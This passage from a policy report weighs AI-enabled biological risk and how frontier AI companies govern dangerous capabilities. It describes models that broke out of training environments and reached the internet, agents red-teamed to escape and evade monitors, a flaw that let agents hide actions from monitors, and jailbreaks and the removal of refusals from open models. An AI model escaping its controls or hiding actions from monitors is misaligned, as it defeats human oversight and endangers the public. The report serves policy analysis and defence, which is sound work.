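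The researchers made and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 (about 6%) produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. Some of the new viruses reproduced faster than the natural one. One was also a solution to an engineering problem that people had previously tried and failed to solve. The study appeared in *Science* in August 2026, almost a year after the researchers first shared it.

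The parts of a genome have to work together, so a change to one part can break another. Scientists had been able to build viruses from known genomes for years, but no AI system had been able to propose a whole new genome that worked. In that sense, the result is an advance, and it could help doctors treat bacterial infections that resist antibiotics.

The experiment does not show that AI can design a human pathogen. The genome had only about 5,400 letters and 11 genes, the models had thousands of examples to learn from, and all 16 working viruses were close relatives of natural ones. The viruses were tested only on bacteria in a dish. A virus that infects people faces a much harder environment, including an immune system, and has to spread from person to person to cause an epidemic.

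The researchers could also test their designs easily by putting each one into bacteria and seeing whether new viruses appeared, so it didn't matter much that 269 of the 285 failed. Someone designing a human pathogen would have no safe or lawful way to find out which designs worked in people. If the success rate were similar or lower, a long list of untested designs might be of little use.

The models also may not understand their designs well enough to apply that understanding to other viruses. Igiogbe distinguishes between producing a design that works and knowing why it works. NTI reports that biological models still struggle with cases that differ a lot from their training data, and with predicting how mutations affect viruses. This is consistent with the tools being good at producing variations on familiar examples but much less reliable at producing something truly new.

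The tools have also required expertise, which has limited who can misuse them. AI agents could lower that barrier by running the tools for the user. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested seven leading models as agents. Many scored around 80% on questions about which tool to use for a given job. All did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of tool it needed.

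Lee and colleagues then asked the agents to operate two of the tools. The agents often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and they frequently failed because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological information didn't reliably help. This suggests that the main obstacle was routine computer work. AI agents have been getting better at such work quickly, so the agents of 2027 will probably have less trouble with it.

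The most capable models often refused tasks, especially those involving viruses, so their scores partly reflect their safeguards, as with SecureBio's index. But safeguards on a chatbot offer limited protection if the design tool is free to download, as many are. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that even a fairly small model can design new bacteriophages after training on the right biological data. A threshold based on computing power would therefore be a poor way to decide which design tools need attention.

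### The misuse cases Anthropic has reported

Exams and trials measure what AI could do for people who want to cause harm, but not whether such people are using it. The developers have some evidence of such use because they monitor how people use their models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of biological misuse.

Five cases is a small number for a company with so many users, but they include only the misuse that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish, so the true number could be higher. Reported cases could also rise because a company improved its monitoring, even if fewer people were attempting misuse. A developer can see what someone asked a model but usually not what they did next, so it is hard to tell a serious attempt from curiosity or to know whether the answers would have worked in a laboratory.

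Reports like these also omit people who don't use the company's services, such as those who download an openly available model and run it on their own computers.

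## What a biological equivalent of the 2026 cyber models would be

SecureBio uses the phrase "Bio Mythos" moment for the point when a model becomes as dangerous in biology as Claude Mythos was in hacking. In August 2026, it argued that this moment is coming and that governments are badly prepared for it. Security experts had followed AI's hacking skills for years and knew roughly what a dangerous model would be able to do. In biology, SecureBio expects that governments may not know when a dangerous ability will appear or even what should count as one.

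SecureBio bases its prediction on test scores. Models have improved at biology from one generation to the next, much as they did at hacking. If general improvements in AI drive both, further gains on biology tests are likely, but it is less clear that those gains would make attacks easier. Hacking can be tested on a simulated network, which is a small version of a real target, but an exam about laboratory work doesn't test the work itself. In the 2025 trial, novices gained far less from AI than the exam scores had suggested. SecureBio recommends more outside testing, and has an interest in it because it tests models for AI companies.

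Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that develops AI tests, also said "we're anticipating a Mythos moment for AI and Bio", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*. He thought a bioweapon incident affecting a whole society was possible within a year, but gave no probability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that the industry had benefited from seeing dangerous abilities arrive in cybersecurity first. In August, Anthropic said Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, Hindustan Times reports.

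David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists did not yet agree on how large the risk was, but he thought that both scientists and policymakers were unprepared.

### What would count as a "Bio Mythos"

A trial could show that a biological equivalent of the 2026 cyber models had arrived for novices. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, proposes a threshold based on a randomised trial in which science graduates try to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the share who succeeded by 10 percentage points. He also proposes a separate test for planning, in which judges from the national security community score attack plans that graduates write with AI help. The plans would have to average at least 7 out of 9.

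Mid-2025 models did not reach the first of these thresholds in the trial with novices, where slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. The trial was small, but a simple calculation from its results puts a 10-point rise outside the margin of error. The tasks did not go as far as making a dangerous virus, so the trial did not test exactly what Righetti proposes.

For experts, Righetti suggests a test in which a team designs a virus with AI's help. A model would cross the threshold if most of a government-appointed panel thought the design likely to be comparable to COVID-19, for example because there was more than a one-in-three chance that each infected person would infect more than one other. The panel would have to judge the design alone, because nobody could safely or lawfully test the virus. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the Financial Times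 that "you can't test biology end to end". In cyber, by contrast, AISI could watch Mythos Preview take over a whole simulated network.

Experts can get some evidence from harmless viruses. Deanna Lee, the host of RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), calls the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria a "powerful warning sign". If the design tools could design a working harmless virus after training on few examples of its kind, that would be a stronger sign, because it would show that they can do more than vary familiar designs.

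SecureBio expects a "spectrum of uplift" in biology rather than a clear line. Each new model might help a few more novices finish a project, without any one release standing out. After the 2025 trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results of repeating it with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030, compared with 5.2% in the original trial.

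Their estimates of danger also rose gradually. They put the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded, 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded. A government could reasonably act at any of these points, so it would have to choose how much risk to accept rather than wait for a test to reveal an obvious threshold.

Design tools may improve in a similar way. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* reports that, for proteins that bind to a chosen target, the biggest recent change has been in the proportion of designs that work. If one design in 100 works, a laboratory needs 100 attempts on average to find one, but if one in five works, it needs only five. A much smaller team can now find the best design, even if that design is no better than before.

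The danger could rise fairly suddenly even if models' abilities improve gradually. One serious mistake can ruin a biological project, so better advice may make little difference until a model gets nearly every step right.

### How biology differs from hacking

| | Hacking | Dangerous biology | Effect on the danger from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model act alone? | Yes, if it has access to computers | No, it needs people or machines in a laboratory | Safer |
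| How soon does an attempt give feedback? | Often within seconds | Often after days or weeks | Safer, but harder to test |
| How quickly can defenders repair the weakness? | Often days for a patch, then longer to install it | Almost 11 months for the first COVID-19 vaccines | Worse |
| Does harm spread by itself? | Only with some malicious software | Only with contagious agents | Worse for contagious agents |
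| Can others see a failed attempt? | Often, in computer records | Often not | Worse |

A hacking model can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and run the code. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and do the physical work. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a bioweapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. Automated laboratories could weaken the protection that this physical work provides. When OpenAI's GPT-5 ran experiments in one, it cut the cost of making a protein by 40%, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*.

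Slow feedback protects people in a similar way. A hacking agent can try thousands of small changes and learn from each failure almost immediately, but someone growing cells has to wait for results. The same delay makes it harder to tell whether a model is dangerous. Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, told the Financial Times that a jump in hacking ability is easy to detect, while checking for one in biology would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

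Defenders are at the greatest disadvantage in making repairs. In April 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, published a fix for a serious flaw called Heartbleed six days after a Google researcher reported it. Installing a fix can take much longer. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack spread through computers whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

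Vaccines take longer still. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna gave its first trial volunteer a vaccine about nine weeks later. The first person outside a trial received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December, almost 11 months after the genome came out. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, so an AI that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would have shortened it only slightly. Health services then had to vaccinate billions of people.

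The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders would be harder to repeat in biology. Early access to a biology model could help scientists prepare tests, drugs and vaccines, but nobody can protect the whole population in advance by sending out an update, as developers can with software.

SecureBio calls biological risks "self-replicating" and "offense-dominant", meaning that attackers have the advantage over defenders. This description fits a contagious virus but not every biological weapon. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, and toxins never do. Some malicious software, such as WannaCry, also copies itself. The more important difference between biological and cyber attacks is that deaths are permanent, whereas a company can restore its computers from backups.

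Failed biological attacks can go almost unnoticed. A company's computer records may show thousands of failed break-in attempts, but a person who fails to grow a virus at home may leave no evidence that anyone recognises. Righetti describes an illegal biological laboratory in Reedley, California, that officials found through a building violation, without knowing what it was. He also cites about eight public cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some experts he spoke to thought the true number was more than ten a year.

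Attackers also have less reason to choose biology. Criminals can make money by breaking into computers and can choose their victims fairly precisely, while a contagious virus would be hard to profit from and could kill the attacker's own friends and supporters. These drawbacks would not deter someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately, so the few people still interested would be unusually dangerous.

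### The argument from numbers

The main reason to worry about novices is that there are so many of them. Amodei writes, in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He expects that if enough such people could easily kill millions, one of them eventually would.

To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose one person in a million wants to cause an epidemic and 30,000 people have the skill to do it. If intent and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03 (30,000 ÷ 1,000,000). If AI raises the number of people with the skill to 3 million, the expected number with both becomes 3. The chance that at least one capable attacker exists rises from about 3% to about 95%, even though no more people want to cause an epidemic than before.

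Righetti replaces these inventions with estimates from past attacks, surveys and interviews. He considers only individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of a contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The second column of the table covers the case in which AI has crossed both of his thresholds for novices and nobody has added safeguards.

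| | Without the AI help | With AI help in the laboratory and in planning |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus and overcome the practical obstacles | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance that such an attack causes an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because Righetti treats intent and skill as related. He estimates that, each year, 0.3 in a million capable people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make such a weapon, compared with 0.03 in a million capable science graduates. Specialists are more likely to think of the idea and to expect it to work. He also assumes that AI help would double the rate for graduates, because people may be more willing to try something that has become easier.

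The invented rate of one in a million looks very high compared with these figures. If 3 million science graduates had the skill and 0.03 in a million tried each year, there would be one attempt about every 11 years. Righetti thinks only about one release in five would cause an epidemic.

Many would-be attackers would also give up. Righetti estimates that, of those who put in a month of work, 32% would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. He had little direct evidence, so he looked at bomb plots and forecasts, and checked his estimates against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. If he is roughly right, AI that cut a year's work to three months would let four times as many people finish. But AI that only helped people already willing to work for a year would not help most potential attackers.

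Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave slightly lower estimates, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI. Their review supports Righetti's judgement but does little to make up for the lack of data. His own range for the yearly chance with AI is wide, from 0.15%, which is a remote danger, to 13%, which would probably mean an epidemic within a decade.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the rarity of attacks

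The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and a wish to kill many people. Righetti estimates that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. *how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts that in July 1993 the cult released anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo but caused no casualties. After several failures with biological agents, it turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent, and killed 13 or 14 people, depending on the source, in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

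Aum's biological failures are good evidence that motive and money were not enough, but they don't rule out AI making a difference, since the cult lacked technical advice, among other things. Poor planning also limited the sarin attack, which Transformer reports could have killed hundreds or even thousands if the cult had carried out its original plan. According to David Manheim, who founded a research group on catastrophic risks, its members "didn't figure out where they should be releasing it and how". Most tests of AI in biology focus on laboratory work, so they could miss help with this kind of planning.

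Aum is only one case, and successful biological attacks are very rare. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that most people with the skill to carry out such an attack don't want to.

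But this record is weaker evidence against the argument from numbers than it seems. Suppose that 30,000 people had been able to cause an epidemic over the past 25 years and that one in a million of them tried each year. The expected number of attempts would be 0.75, so there would still be a 47% chance of seeing none. With 3 million capable people, the same rate would mean an average of three attempts a year. So 25 years without an attempt is compatible with frequent attempts once many more people have the skill.

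The record is stronger evidence about large groups than about loners. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and that COVID-19 did not seem to make biological weapons more important to either group. Loners may have fewer people they want to protect. They may also copy one another, so one widely reported attack could raise the rate of attempts for years. The argument from numbers treats intent as fixed, so it doesn't account for such a change.

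According to the Financial Times, University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found that Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria, had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices. This shows that terrorists will seek help from chatbots, but these militants wanted help with weapons they already understood.

A person can also have both skill and intent without AI. The main suspect in the 2001 letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) explains that the five worrying cases Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved scientists. Users in those cases hid which countries they were in, according to War on the Rocks. According to a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis, enikos.gr's *New York Times*, some requests appeared to come from state laboratories. If so, counting potential lone attackers leaves out people who already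 have colleagues, equipment and a government behind them. There are far fewer of these people than potential lone attackers, but even modest help from AI could matter more to them.

### How experts' estimates change with AI

In the largest survey of experts on this question, 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' median estimates from 2025.

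| Situation | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Experts' starting estimate | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

A constant yearly risk of 0.3% would mean about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, and a yearly risk of 1.5% would mean about a 14% chance. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase in yearly risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The experts therefore thought that AI could be quite dangerous, but that ordinary precautions could prevent most of the extra harm if companies and governments adopted them.

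Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the best virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Read literally, the survey therefore implies that the risk was already 1.5%. But when the institute asked a new group of 77 forecasters later that year, their median estimate was still 0.3%.

This suggests that people found the test less alarming once a model had passed it and no disaster had followed. It doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups were different. The shift could be a sensible correction, because answering questions is easier than laboratory work, or it could be complacency, because even with a yearly risk of 1.5%, there would usually be no epidemic in the first year.

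The laboratory trial then lowered the estimates a little. Of the 65 people in the second group who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 reduced their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The estimates behind these medians varied widely. Before the trial results, the middle half of the second group's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The figures also cover accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, as well as terrorism. Righetti's model is not independent of the first survey, because he co-wrote the survey paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and used the survey's answers in his own estimates.

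### The case for doubt

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the New York Times that chatbots such as Claude have had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, enikos.gr reports. Chatbots learn mostly from what scientists have already written. They can gather this material quickly and find connections in it, but they have no deep understanding of biology beyond existing discoveries. Endy thinks this could change as models made for biological research develop.

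Endy has doubts about chatbots, but he takes the biological danger seriously. In a 2025 report, he warned of futures in which "anyone, anywhere will gain the capacity to source any toxin or pathogen", according to The Washington Times (2025). The spread of biotechnology could bring this about even if chatbots stopped improving, so if Endy is right, a government that concentrated on chatbots would be monitoring the wrong technology.

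Manheim told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He thinks it is because most people don't want to commit it and are busy with other things. If motive is the main thing missing, giving millions of people more skill will change less than you would expect from the exam scores. He also objects to treating AI in biology as one thing, because a chatbot that explains a paper and a tool that designs proteins help different people with different problems, and a single forecast of "AI biorisk" mixes these together.

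A further objection is that biological weapons are hard to make. Olvera concluded this in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* after interviewing biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience, and she thinks AI may not change it much in the near term. War on the Rocks describes a stronger version, which it associates with the biologists Claus Wilke and David Bellamy. On this view, designing a virus is so difficult that AI will add nothing to what the best people can do, and even states would struggle to assemble the expertise to produce one.

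The evidence for alarm has also been thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on chatbots and design tools and found it new, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. It argued that a confident answer needs a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a reliable way to test it. The laboratory trial has since provided one such test, and its result was closer to what the sceptics expected.

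The sceptics have the stronger argument about complete novices using the chatbots of 2025, but their case is weaker for later models and for people with some training. A chatbot can help someone repeat what specialists already know without discovering anything new. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that a chatbot can answer endless follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong, which a search engine can't. He also warns that nobody knows how many past plots failed, were stopped or proved too difficult. If many people have tried and failed for lack of skill, Manheim's explanation of why attacks are rare is incomplete.

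The disagreement is about whether motive or skill is scarcer among the few people who might attempt an attack. Intelligence agencies may have useful evidence on this, but there are too few public cases to settle it.

### Whether automated AI research would bring it sooner

Automated AI research would probably bring the novice milestone closer. Teaching someone to repeat known work mostly requires existing knowledge, good explanations, and the ability to spot mistakes in a photograph or a confused question. Developers can improve all of these by building better general models, without new biology. Models' hacking skill seems to have grown in much the same way. Faster AI research could also produce agents that run biological design tools reliably, which would help people who can't use the tools themselves.

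A biological equivalent would help less with discovering truly new threats, because biology depends on experiments and data. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist, notes that the tools behind the AI-designed bacterial viruses had learned from 14,266 genomes of one viral group. Most of the designs still failed. He argues in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm* that the relevant data would be far scarcer for harder questions about how viruses behave. Better algorithms may learn more from the same data, but they can't recover information that nobody has measured.

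AI can greatly speed up the analysis of existing data. In October 2026, OpenAI and its partners used about 2,000 agents to analyse data from roughly 8 million mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Hindustan Times. Other people had already collected the data, which was the slow part. Suppose a project needs six months of laboratory work and four months of thinking and analysis. If AI did the thinking and analysis instantly, the project would still take six months, which is only about 1.7 times as fast.

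Robots could shorten the laboratory work by running many experiments at once, but cells would still need time to grow, and experiments that depend on earlier results would still have to run in order. For new threats, doubling the pace of AI research would probably speed up biology by much less. That could change if AI learned to predict the results of experiments well enough to replace most of them, which it can't yet do for unfamiliar viruses.

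Faster AI research would also make the novice milestone harder to notice. Laboratory trials already lag behind the newest models. If AI progress doubled in speed, models would advance as much during a year-long trial as they now do in two years. By the time the results came out, novices could already be using models well past the threshold the trial was meant to detect.

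## What companies and governments do when a threshold is crossed

When a model crosses a threshold, the company's response depends mostly on a policy that it wrote for itself.

### What the companies promise

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI attaches explicit duties to the two levels in each area.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Strong protection against theft, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
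| Hacking | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Strong protection against theft | The same |

The High level for self-improvement has the lightest requirement, which is that OpenAI protect the model against theft. It does not limit how much OpenAI uses the model for research. GPT-6.2 Astra had also reached High in biology, which requires the same protection, so the November finding that it had reached High in self-improvement added little to what OpenAI had to do.

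At the Critical threshold, OpenAI is supposed to stop development until it has decided what protection would be adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not decided this when it published the framework in April 2025. OpenAI set stricter rules for Astra in August 2026, when the model was already in training. Pausing only the work that did not meet those rules was a reasonable way to apply the policy, but OpenAI wrote the rules at the point when it had the most to lose from them.

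OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revision that introduced this exception. The conditions limit the damage, but another developer's careless release could still lead OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

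Anthropic's thresholds trigger fewer fixed requirements. Since February 2026 it has relied mainly on a roadmap of future safeguards and regular risk reports, in which it explains how dangerous its models are with their current protections. For more dangerous models, Anthropic also lists measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but it does not promise to adopt them alone.

Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, before the company releases a model that has reached one of its Critical Capability Levels. For advanced AI research abilities, it also calls for one before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

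### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected violations.

It is less clear who does the underlying work at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

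At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have the main say in whether a model is safe enough to use. The officer is Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions in METR's report. Google's own governance bodies review DeepMind's safety cases. At all three companies, the people making these decisions work for the company that wants to use the model.

Outsiders mostly see what a company publishes. OpenAI promises to describe its tests and its reasons for releasing a model, but it may redact these descriptions to protect safety or trade secrets. It brings in outside testers if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available, so a company could follow these rules without any outsider examining the model.

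### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for a model, but it dropped that promise in the policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

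Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors raced ahead.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, replied in the same article that the danger could now grow gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could set off that alarm.

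Anthropic's argument is strong against a long pause by one company, because that company would lose influence and might not delay dangerous AI by much. The argument is weaker against a pause of a few weeks to fix a particular problem. The new condition also fails when companies are closely matched, which is when they have the strongest reason to cut corners.

Anthropic has since delayed the main training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. The company said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

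### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its own models had broken out of their test or training environments.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be at Critical in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on August 28.

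OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research computers and to monitor more of its models' work. Detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so a company that skipped it would save a lot of computing power.

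The second pause began after September 20, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. It has since built a "control room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. Before resuming, it told teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while evading its monitors.

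In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause led to better security, but OpenAI alone decided when it was good enough to resume training.

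OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

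In an essay on September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, ETV Bharat reports. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a separate project that the company had arranged earlier.

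OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

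Depending on the project, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the staff responsible. Such access is much better than testing a finished model from outside, because most of the risks from automated research arise before release. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer placements to follow.

The evaluators cannot stop a training run, and OpenAI chose them. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish what it finds. METR's experience at Anthropic shows how much a company can still remove from a public report. OpenAI says the work supports its commitments under a White House accord that it and five other companies signed in September, but the accord is voluntary.

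### Proposals to slow automated research

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not ask companies to stop immediately. IFP points out that its request to the government is broad enough to cover many policies.

IFP proposes a conditional rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to cause severe harm, and at what level. A company that passed that level would have incentives to move chips and staff into safety research, defences or useful applications of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. The rule is easier to defend than a general slowdown because people who doubt that AI research will accelerate can agree to a rule they never expect to take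 effect.

IFP makes 23 recommendations to prepare for this. It says Congress should require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also says CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, should get at least $84 million a year and write guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities.

Several of IFP's recommendations concern verification. If two countries agreed to limit certain kinds of training, each would need a way to check what the other's data centres were doing without seeing all its secrets. IFP wants the government and industry to develop such methods and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare shared guidelines.

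In a November 30 proposal from OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going past each limit. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

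The first limit would depend on whether developers could still reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggests defining the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

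### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration opposes a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Vice President JD Vance argued in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race that the United States must win for its economy and national security. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump said that fifty different sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups.

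The argument about rivals is a strong reason for the United States not to slow down alone. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, the United States could lose its lead and the world would get dangerous AI only slightly later. The argument is much weaker against developing ways to verify an agreement, which would cost little and would not commit anyone to slowing down. The administration has also been inconsistent, since it used export controls to take Fable 5 offline for 18 days.

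There are also drawbacks unrelated to China. IFP warns that slower AI progress could delay economic growth and cures for diseases, and that governments could misuse a new system of control. An agreement among the leading companies could protect them from newer competitors. OpenAI argues that commercial competition limits the concentration of power, which is in tension with its call for the leading companies to agree on limits.

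The drawbacks of a slowdown would be easier to accept if anyone could show that it would prevent a disaster, but nobody knows how strong the feedback loop in AI research is. A conditional rule partly avoids this problem because most of the drawbacks come only after a company passes the threshold. The rule would still fail if officials set the threshold badly or discovered too late that a company had passed it.

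### Refusals, monitoring and vetted users in biology

In biology, safeguards can also come from outside AI companies. RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop a weapon, according to Hindustan Times. It recommends several layers, including limits on access, checks on materials, detection of misuse, and the ability to deter and respond to attacks.

The first layer is the model's refusal to help, usually backed by filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Refusals stop casual misuse, but a jailbreak can get past them. OpenAI offers vetted people a $50,000 bounty for breaking its biology safeguards, so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Stricter filters also block more harmless questions. Those on Claude Fable 5 at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, and in August Anthropic changed them to cut the false blocks by about 85%.

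Monitoring can catch someone the filters miss, for example by connecting a series of requests that each look harmless. The company can then close the account or tell the authorities. But the company sees only what the person does with its model, and someone who already has the answer may not need to use the model again.

Companies give some scientists wider access after checking who they are. Anthropic extended this to more life-science professionals in September. OpenAI has a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, and a programme for vetted developers working on defences against pandemics. Vetted access lets useful research continue while filters for the public stay strict. Vetting can't stop a scientist with a legitimate job and bad intentions, though, so companies still need to monitor vetted users.

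None of these measures works on an openly released model once people have downloaded it. They can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them, and train it to stop refusing. The best open models are some months behind the leading models. If the gap were six months, an ability that first appeared behind strong safeguards in January could be available without them in July. Safeguards on the leading models would then give people six months to prepare other defences.

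### Synthetic DNA and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

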